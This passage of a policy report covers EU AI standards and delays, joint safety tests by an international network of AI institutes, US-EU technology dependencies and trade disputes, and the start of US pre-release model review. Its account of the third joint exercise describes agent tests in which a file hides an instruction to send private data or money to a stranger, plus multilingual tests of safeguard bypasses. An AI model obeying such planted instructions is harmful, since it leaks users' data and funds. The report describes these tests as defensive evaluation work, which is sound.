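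The distinction is real, and the Commission had a fair reason to insist on it. But it meant that JTC 21 had to write EN 18286 as a separate standard, and a company with an ISO certificate now has to work out what else the European text requires.

### The delay and the AI Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and the extended deadline of August 2025. The Commission attributed the extension partly to the subject being new and technically complex. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. All the standards except EN 18286 were still in development in October 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it will probably need an extension.

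The missing standards were one reason why the EU postponed part of the AI Act. Negotiators for the member states and the Parliament agreed on the change on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July and also gave the AI Office its wider responsibilities. It moved the duties for high-risk systems as follows:

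| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's preamble, the late appointment of national authorities also contributed to the delay, so the original dates might have been missed even if the standards had been ready on time. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements whose technical details were unfinished. But people affected by high-risk systems now have to wait longer for protection, and the promised standards could be late again.

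The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of companies that make frontier models. These companies lack a harmonised standard too, because all ten topics in the Commission's request concern high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models. For now, developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity, which leaves the AI Office freer to decide that a developer has fallen short.

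A proper standard may be years away. The first citation came about three years and five months after the first request. At that pace, a request for frontier-model standards issued in January 2027 would lead to a first citation in mid-2030. The committee could draft faster by starting from the Code. But it would also have to agree on how to test frontier models, and the public bodies that have tried to do this together have found it difficult.

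### The international network and its first tests

The US and the EU have tried to work together mainly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with the American institute as its first chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU (represented by its AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

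The network held its first joint exercise for that meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, on general academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The tests did not cover dangerous capabilities. The exercise was a trial to see whether separate institutes could conduct the same test and get comparable results.

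The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented the second joint test in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Developers do much of their safety testing in English, but a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu. Testers therefore gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the scoring also varied, because the testers used another language model to score the responses, and its scores did not always match those of human reviewers.

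Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led that exercise. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, but not the United States.

### The third exercise

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's institute led the other part, on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

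For fraud and leaks, the testers adapted tasks from seven public datasets, and Kenya contributed ten new ones on fraud. There were 158 tasks in all, half on each subject. The tasks presented three kinds of danger:

- A user openly asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the job.
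- A user asks for something harmless in a careless way. In one task the agent has to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password. The agent should leave the password out or ask first.

The tools were simulated, so no agent could defraud a real person. Some of the original datasets used a language model to imitate the tools, and its responses could vary between runs, so the testers wrote the simulations by hand. They ran the tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

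Two unnamed models served as agents, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. Two other models judged each agent's full record of reasoning, tool use and final answer. The testers used two judges because of what they had learned from the second exercise, which had only one. Human annotators then gave their own verdicts, and the testers counted how often they disagreed with the judges. The annotators could consult the judges' verdicts while forming their own, so the count may understate disagreement.

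The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The tests gave the Office, which supervises frontier models in the EU, practical experience a month before the AI Act's duties for those models began to apply. The Commission's main lesson was that small changes in a test's design can significantly alter the result. Seah and colleagues devote separate appendices to variations in the agents' instructions and to bugs in the virtual machines, the sealed-off simulated computers used in the tests.

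The United States did not take part in the third exercise either, although American representatives attended the network's meeting in Vancouver where the results came out. The two later exercises were therefore joint tests between the EU and other countries. They showed that the AI Office could work with foreign institutes but gave it no practice in testing alongside CAISI.

### Why the same test gives different results

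Some of the variation is chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Three of the datasets in the third exercise supplied 25 tasks each on leaks. Suppose an agent behaves safely 80% of the time. With 25 independent tasks, the standard error of its measured score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points

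Scores between about 64% and 96% would then be unsurprising, so two offices could report 70% and 90% for the same agent without either making a mistake.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a simulated computer on each independent try, an office that allows one try will measure a success rate of about 20%. An office that allows five and counts any success will measure about 67%, because 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67. The first figure is a better guide to the agent's reliability, while the second is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. Time limits, the choice of tools and the wording of the instructions also affect the measured rate. A broken virtual machine can make a task impossible, which makes the agent look less capable than it is.

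Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In the third exercise, when a user's request was careless, an agent failed if it could not operate the tools, even though it had done no harm. If an agent acted safely in 12 of 20 such tasks, did harm in 3 and got stuck in 5, its pass rate would be 60% with the stuck cases counted as failures and 80% with them left out. A regulator who saw only the pass rate would not know whether the agent was dangerous or just unable to use the tools.

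Translation also made testing harder because the testers had to decide which parts of a tool's code to translate. They tried to match how programmers who speak each language write code. A Korean programmer may write much of a program in English, so a fully translated test would be consistent but unrealistic.

Frontier testing is hard to turn into a harmonised standard. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires reproducible tests and instructions that leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests of frontier models involve many such choices, and the network's exercises suggest that even willing partners need long discussions to settle them.

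### A new name and a shared guide

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego, where the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that the UK would coordinate the group. The new name dropped the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already removed from theirs. Dropping the word probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

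The meeting focused on automated evaluations, in which software rather than a person runs and scores the tests. NIST said in February 2026 that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. It also promised that CAISI would continue to advocate in the network for "U.S. interests" and rigorous measurement.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a voluntary guide to evaluation methods. It covers, among other things, how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose suitable tests. Both CAISI and the AI Office belong to the network, and the guide comes closer to the Joint Roadmap's aims than anything the Trade and Technology Council produced on testing. Because it covers only automated tests, it is less useful for some of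 the most important questions about biological weapons, where researchers may need to watch people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

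## What each side depends on the other for

The tests and standards that American and European officials work on together are a small part of the commercial relationship between the US and the EU. Trade in goods and services between them was worth €1.8 trillion in 2025 (Corlin, 2026, *Four things to know one year after the Turnberry agreement*). Frontier models depend on part of that trade. European companies make machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs, while American companies design the chips, rent out computers that contain them and train most of the models. The timings below are rough estimates.

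| Link | Who could cut it off | How soon it would hurt | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| European lithography machines and optics | Dutch and German governments, through export licences | Months for spare parts, years for new factories | None for the most advanced chips |
| American-designed AI chips | US Commerce Department | Months, because installed chips keep working | Few, and mostly weaker |
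| American cloud services | The provider or the US government | Hours or days | European providers, after a long migration |
| American frontier models | The developer or the US government | At once | European and open-weight models, usually less capable |
| European customers | European Commission and member states | Months or years | Sales elsewhere, which take time to build |

### The supply chain

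A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines focus it with mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes. Another German company, Trumpf, supplies the lasers that help generate the light.

The United States has tried for years to control where these machines are sold. It pressed the Netherlands to stop selling the best ones to China, over ASML's objections, according to the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*. It later sought European controls on components, which would have affected Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical company BASF. The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington and raised concerns about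 the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

ASML's monopoly gives Europe limited power over the United States. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on a manufacturer in Taiwan that buys the lithography machines, so a European embargo would first hit Taiwan, South Korea and the chip factories in the United States. ASML builds the machines' light source in San Diego, so the United States could stop production too. An embargo would also work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using their existing machines until they needed parts or engineers from ASML.

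The EU, in turn, depends on the United States for AI chips. About 96% of the AI chips used in the EU come from the United States, according to Libertatea's *La un an de la acordul comercial dintre SUA și UE*, a Romanian account of a review by POLITICO. Most of these are American designs made in Asian factories. If the US government stopped exports, existing European data centres would still run, but their owners could not expand them or replace them with faster ones. This would hurt within months because AI developers want more computing power every year.

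A cloud customer has no such protection. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. The computers are often in Frankfurt or Dublin, but the provider can close an account from anywhere. European providers can handle many ordinary tasks, but switching to them is difficult. A bank that has built its systems around one provider's databases and security tools may need years to rebuild them for another.

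A developer can withdraw access to a model even faster, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when a US order barred foreigners from two of its models. Replacing a model is technically easier than replacing a cloud provider, since a programmer can often connect an application to another model in a few days. But open-weight models and those from the French developer Mistral do not match the best American systems, so they may not be good enough for a security team trying to find flaws before an attacker does.

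American companies in turn need European customers, though it is hard to say how much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most of that revenue came from advertising, and the region includes many countries outside the EU, so the figure is only a rough guide to what companies might earn from selling AI models in Europe. The market still has room to grow. According to The Brussels Times, von der Leyen said in November 2026 that 37% of EU businesses had used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland.

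The EU could restrict that market in several ways. The Commission can order changes to a product or fine its maker, and since 2023 an EU regulation against economic coercion has allowed it to limit a foreign country's access to European services markets. An American official with the right legal authority could stop a model the same day, but under that regulation the Commission has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states must then agree that coercion has taken place.

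### The trade statement of August 2025

Von der Leyen and Trump agreed on the outline of a trade deal at Trump's golf club in Turnberry, Scotland, on 27 July 2025. Details followed on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). The United States would charge a tariff of 15% on most European goods, and the EU would remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Among the other terms were three large sums:

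- The EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.
- European companies "are expected to invest" another $600 billion in strategic sectors in the United States through 2028.
- The EU intends to buy American gas, oil and nuclear products worth $750 billion through 2028.

None of the verbs creates a duty, and the Commission cannot order a carmaker to build a factory in Georgia. It arrived at the $600 billion by asking large European companies what they were investing or planning to invest, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), which also summarised POLITICO's review. By the Commission's count, companies have since pledged €242 billion, but Corlin dates that count to early 2025. If the date is right, the pledges came before the deal and did not result from it.

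The energy pledge can look like a success or a failure depending on how progress is counted. The EU bought $15 billion of American oil and gas products between January and April 2026, and at that rate it would need about 16 years to reach the pledged $750 billion. The Commission prefers to add signed contracts to deliveries, which gives more than $250 billion for 2025. *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep* (Gijs, Munster and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the energy target had never been realistic.

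The chip pledge is easier to keep, partly because it has no deadline. At an assumed $40,000 each, $40 billion would buy a million chips. According to *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, by the Washington think tank CEPA, spending that much by 2028 would require the EU to enlarge its own budget for American chips or count what member states buy outside EuroHPC, the joint European supercomputing programme. CEPA thought the simplest solution would be to take longer. Nearly all the AI chips in Europe are already American, so the EU in effect promised to keep buying them.

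The accompanying language on security places more demands on the EU, which plans to adopt and maintain technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". Once it has done so, the United States will "endeavour to facilitate such exports". A European government could tighten its controls to match American ones and still have to wait for chips. The South China Morning Post read "destinations of concern" as a euphemism for China, which the statement never names.

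In two other provisions, which are closer to testing, the two sides intend to accept each other's car standards and commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. The statement has no similar provision for AI models, and it covers nothing on AI apart from the chips.

Both sides have carried out the tariff terms, but slowly and with complications. The European Parliament approved the EU's part by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, and the EU removed its tariffs on 1 July. Lawmakers set the concessions to expire on 31 December 2029 and allowed the Commission to suspend them if the United States breaks its side of the deal. The US Supreme Court had ruled in February that the tariffs underlying the deal were illegal, so the administration had to rebuild them under other laws.

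On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 15% on EU goods, this time over alleged overcapacity in European manufacturing. The rate could instead be 20% if the administration finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Commission spokesman Olof Gill rejected the accusation and said the EU expected the 15% ceiling to hold, according to Frankl (2026), in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

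### How digital rules became a tariff question

The August statement commits both sides to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", without listing any. The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecom companies would collect from large senders of internet traffic such as Netflix or Google. Both sides also promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. The text mentions neither the Digital Markets Act, which limits how dominant platforms may treat competitors, nor the AI Act. American officials could conclude that the EU had agreed to soften such laws, while European officials could conclude that the deal did not cover them.

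The argument has since been mostly about money. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July the Commission fined Google €890 million over its dominance in digital markets. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the Turnberry deal. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Corlin, 2026, *One year on, is the Turnberry deal already at risk?*).

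Washington also used its steel and aluminium tariffs to put pressure on the EU. They stood at 50% in July 2026, and the EU badly wanted them lower. In October the Trump administration repeated that it would not reduce them, or tariffs on various other goods, unless Brussels enforced the Digital Markets Act more gently. The Commission passed the message to national governments, according to a POLITICO report quoted in Penfrat (2026). The next day Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the deal was working and that metals were among the issues still unresolved, according to ABC Color's *Sefcovic destaca estabilización del comercio UE-EE.UU. y alerta del déficit con China* (2026).

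Some of the American complaints have substance. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion column on a conservative website, reports that in November the European Parliament's industry committee took up draft changes to a telecoms law that could permit network usage fees. The fees would break the EU's explicit promise in the August statement, though the committee draft is still far from becoming law. The column also quotes the French minister for Europe, Benjamin Haddad, calling a Google fine of roughly $5 billion "a new revenue stream", which makes it harder to persuade Americans that the fines are only about competition.

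The same column urged Trump to open the Section 301 investigation formally, which implies that he had not done so four months after his announcement. He has directed his threats mainly at competition law, platform rules and digital taxes, not at the EU's requirements for frontier models. But if the Commission fined an American AI developer for an inadequate risk assessment, the White House could easily treat the fine as another digital trade barrier.

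### Export controls and Pax Silica

American chip controls are meant mainly to keep advanced technology from China, but they have also divided the EU. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, a large middle group faced licences and limits on quantity, and rivals such as China faced strict controls or refusal. Many EU members were in the first tier. Those in the second included Greece, Portugal, Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, although several of them strongly supported American security policy.

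This conflicted with the EU's single market, in which a company in Munich can sell equipment to one in Warsaw as freely as to one in Hamburg. Under the American rule, the sale to Warsaw might have needed a licence from Washington. A German cloud company with Polish customers could have had a similar problem. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, saying it stifled American innovation. As the Atlantic Council notes, the administration said little in its announcement about what the rule meant for allies.

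Europeans can now buy the chips more easily but have little assurance that this will last, which makes it hard for companies to plan a data centre for 2029. The Atlantic Council finds that European leaders worry that a deal with China could change any part of American policy, and that it isn't clear whether Washington uses its chip export controls for security, revenue or industrial policy.

Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains, is a partial answer because it brings allies into the American system. Sweden joined in March 2026, but the EU was still outside it in April. That month Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the initiative, publicly attacked EU technology rules, telling Europeans that Americans were "not willing to be politely silent", according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026).

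The EU joined two months later. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June and presented it as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty. Germany and the Netherlands signed the same week. China's control of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, had given them a reason to sign. China produces about 90% of the world's gallium, and in April 2026 its worldwide gallium exports fell to 3 kilograms, according to SEMI Europe. Neither America nor Europe can quickly solve this supply problem alone.

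The declaration is a political commitment, and the Commission confirmed that it is not legally binding, according to Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays a Euronews report. According to the same report, France dismissed the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects to the procedure, because national ambassadors authorised the signature in early June without a debate in the European Parliament or a published assessment of the consequences.

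At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Commission's announcement concerns only the supply-chain text. The Commission can promise to secure chip supplies without conflicting with the AI Act, but a promise to avoid strict regulation would be awkward because it enforces the Act. The American plan to expand the alliance, which several EU countries questioned in November, makes it harder to keep the two commitments separate.

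### A risk that banks share

Finance gives the US and the EU their clearest common reason to examine new models early. Banks in Milan and Chicago run many of the same operating systems, databases and free software components, often on the same three companies' clouds. When a model finds a serious flaw in one of these, the same flaw exists in hundreds of banks. Anthropic developed its model Mythos to find such flaws so that defenders could repair them.

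Repairing most of the banks would not be enough. Suppose that 50 large banks run the same faulty program, and that each has a 95% chance of installing the repair within a week, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are safe after a week is:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

An attacker who tried every bank would therefore find at least one unprotected about 92% of the time, even though each bank had been fairly diligent and its supervisor might have had no complaint.

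The damage can spread beyond the bank that was slow. If a bank in Frankfurt cannot send payments, a bank in New York does not receive money it expected that day and may delay its own payments. A similar technical failure happened by accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, which an attacker would not have done.

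European supervisors had begun to address banks' reliance on a few technology companies before the latest AI models appeared. An EU law on digital resilience in finance, which has applied since January 2025, lets them oversee technology companies on which many banks depend. In November 2025 they designated 19 such companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The law lets supervisors examine how these providers manage failures, but it does not give them early access to new AI models to see what flaws they would find in the providers' software.

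At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, leaders said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Von der Leyen argued there that European access to the best models was in America's interest too, because "our financial systems are interconnected". American and European financial regulators also discussed AI at their own forum in Brussels that month.

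These conversations are useful, but bank engineers need more than a study of financial stability to repair a payment system. They need early notice of the flaw and, preferably, access to the model that found it. The US Treasury's new clearinghouse is designed to share this information among American agencies and companies. European supervisors have no guaranteed place in it, although a French bank that remains vulnerable is also a problem for its American counterparties.

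### The European response

On 3 June 2026 the Commission published a package of measures meant to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology. Two of its four parts are proposed laws that the member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on. The Chips Act 2.0 would extend public support to the whole chip supply chain and encourage the design of AI chips in Europe. The Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up data centre construction and sort cloud services into four assurance levels, which would determine what public bodies may buy. The other two parts are a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology in the energy sector.

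The two proposed laws are supposed to support each other. Ministries and hospitals would buy more European cloud services, the cloud companies would need more chips, and European chip designers would have customers. The idea is sensible, because a shortage of customers has been a weakness of European technology policy. But a new chip takes years to design, and public bodies may have to pay more for a less capable service in the meantime.

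The EU is also planning seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and mobilising about €30 billion for them. EU leaders discussed the gigafactories in Dublin on 13 November 2026, at their first long debate on AI. The Brussels Times reported that von der Leyen told the leaders technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion of investment and promised a proposal on how to finance it. The gigafactory money is about 6% of that sum. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

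Nearly all the chips in these gigafactories will probably be American, at least at first, and buying them would help the EU to keep its $40 billion promise. The gigafactories would still make Europe less vulnerable to being cut off. Losing access to rented computers can do harm within hours, but Europe could keep using chips it owned after their makers stopped selling to it, so the harm would take months or years. The gigafactories would not by themselves produce a frontier model, which also requires researchers, data and a company willing to spend heavily on training.

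Private capital also makes sovereignty harder to achieve. In 2026, the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, once among Germany's best-known AI developers (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Cohere's chief executive wants to offer customers in all the G7 countries ownership of their models, data and computing. Using a Canadian supplier may be a good way for Germany to rely less on the United States, but it diversifies Germany's suppliers more than it gives the country sovereignty.

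### Common interest and American leverage

Many officials on both sides believe mutual dependence gives them a reason to cooperate. This is true for cybersecurity, since the same software flaws threaten both. The reasoning is weaker for much of the rest of the supply chain. America needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, but that doesn't give it a reason to show the Commission its test results. Dependence can also drive the two sides apart. The Atlantic Council warns that Europeans become keener to find other suppliers when Washington acts alone too often. The June suspension had that effect. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said it showed that countries cut off from advanced models could be "extremely vulnerable".

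A harsher view is that Europe depends on the US so much more than the reverse that Washington can dictate terms. The Turnberry tariff deal partly supports this view, since Europe accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports while removing its own on American industrial goods. Over the following year, Europe also softened its rules on deforestation and methane and scaled back its sustainability laws. Pressure from Washington was only part of the reason, since European businesses had also asked for some of these changes and the Commission had proposed the cuts to the sustainability laws before the deal.

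The pressure has achieved much less on digital law. The Commission fined Google a month after Trump threatened 100% tariffs. By August, the EU planned no further concessions even on the environmental rules, according to several people familiar with its position cited in CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments*. When the EU postponed part of the AI Act that summer, it left the duties for frontier models in place. Those duties fall mainly on American companies, so they would have been an obvious target if Washington could dictate European policy.

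A threat to cut off technology would be much stronger than a threat of tariffs, and Europe has no response that would work as quickly. But carrying it out would also hurt the United States. Anthropic could comply with the June order only by suspending the two models for everyone, including its American customers. A longer suspension would lose American companies European revenue and give European governments a strong argument for spending the €500 billion. Washington's leverage is therefore greatest in short disputes over particular models, and weakens as Europeans get time to prepare.

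Neither side can easily turn these dependencies into a bargain over pre-release review, because different agencies control them. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, the Commission's competition officials handle the cases against Google, and the Trade Representative handles American tariffs. The AI Office therefore cannot offer lithography machines in exchange for American test results, and CAISI cannot offer a lower tariff on steel.

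## How the United States began reviewing models before release, 2024 to summer 2026

The US government first got regular access to unreleased AI models through two voluntary agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would provide its major new models before and after public release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting and left out some frontier developers.

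### An early test

The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's model o1 shortly before its release on 5 December 2024. They ran separate tests and gave OpenAI the findings before the public could use the model, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The testers asked questions with known answers, had o1 work through tasks as an agent, and had scientists watch it work. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped the Americans with the hacking tests. The institutes compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

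| Test | Tester | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The American and British institutes got opposite results when they tested o1's hacking ability. In the American test, o1 solved 18 challenges and its nearest rival solved 14, but in the British test o1 did worse than a rival. A government with only one of these results could easily have misjudged whether o1 was an advance. The testers warned that small differences might be due to chance.

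The version of the model that the institutes received often made mistakes when using tools, so they rewrote prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. A version better adapted to tools might have scored higher, and the institutes limited their claims to the version they had. Pre-release tests often have this problem because the developer may still be changing the model while officials examine it.

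In biology, the American testers found o1 about as good as the best earlier models on multiple-choice research questions, and better when they gave it specialised software. The British testers did not publish their biology results.

### Published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement because it can download them and run them on rented chips. In November 2025, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

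NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, explains the method in more detail. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the benchmarks used unpublished tasks, which a developer cannot easily train a model to pass.

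To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treated each model as a student with some ability θ and each task as an exam question with some difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

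In DeepSeek's own tests, its model had matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. The gap was wide in hacking, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% of difficult challenges and DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32%.

The lag matters for pre-release review because it gives defenders time to repair the flaws an American model finds before anyone can download a model of similar ability. If Chinese developers release open models about eight months behind the American frontier, defenders have roughly that long. The estimate is an average over five fields, so the lag in hacking alone could be longer or shorter.

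### Why Mythos changed minds

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not make generally available. It published a 244-page model card, which describes what the model can do and what risks it poses. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

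Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws first, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). This gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic organised it privately, and no law gave the government a say in who got the model.

Mythos was also a general-purpose model, as Willison pointed out, not a specialised hacking tool. Officials therefore had reason to expect similar hacking skills in the next general-purpose models from other developers, some of whom might be less cautious.

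The government could not easily use the model itself. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By early May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

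On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order with a government review process for new models. Officials had already described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

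Mythos probably sped up a change that had already begun. The White House cyber office had also been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local government. One source told Axios that this plan was in the works before Mythos appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

### The agreements of 5 May 2026

A day after the New York Times report, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the AI Action Plan and instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

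NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. If an ordinary chatbot refuses to write an attack program, that shows the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have written the program. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model if they stole it or got past its filters. It doesn't show how hard the filters are to get past, so a complete review also needs to test the ordinary version.

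The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This is useful for testing what a model knows about building weapons, because both the questions and the correct answers may contain secret information. Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not list the evaluations or give any results, so outsiders cannot tell how many were as thorough as the o1 test, or whether any developer delayed or changed a model because of an evaluation.

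### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The executive order took longer. Trump called off a signing on 21 May, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). A draft from May reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the cut to fears that a long review would hurt American companies competing with China.

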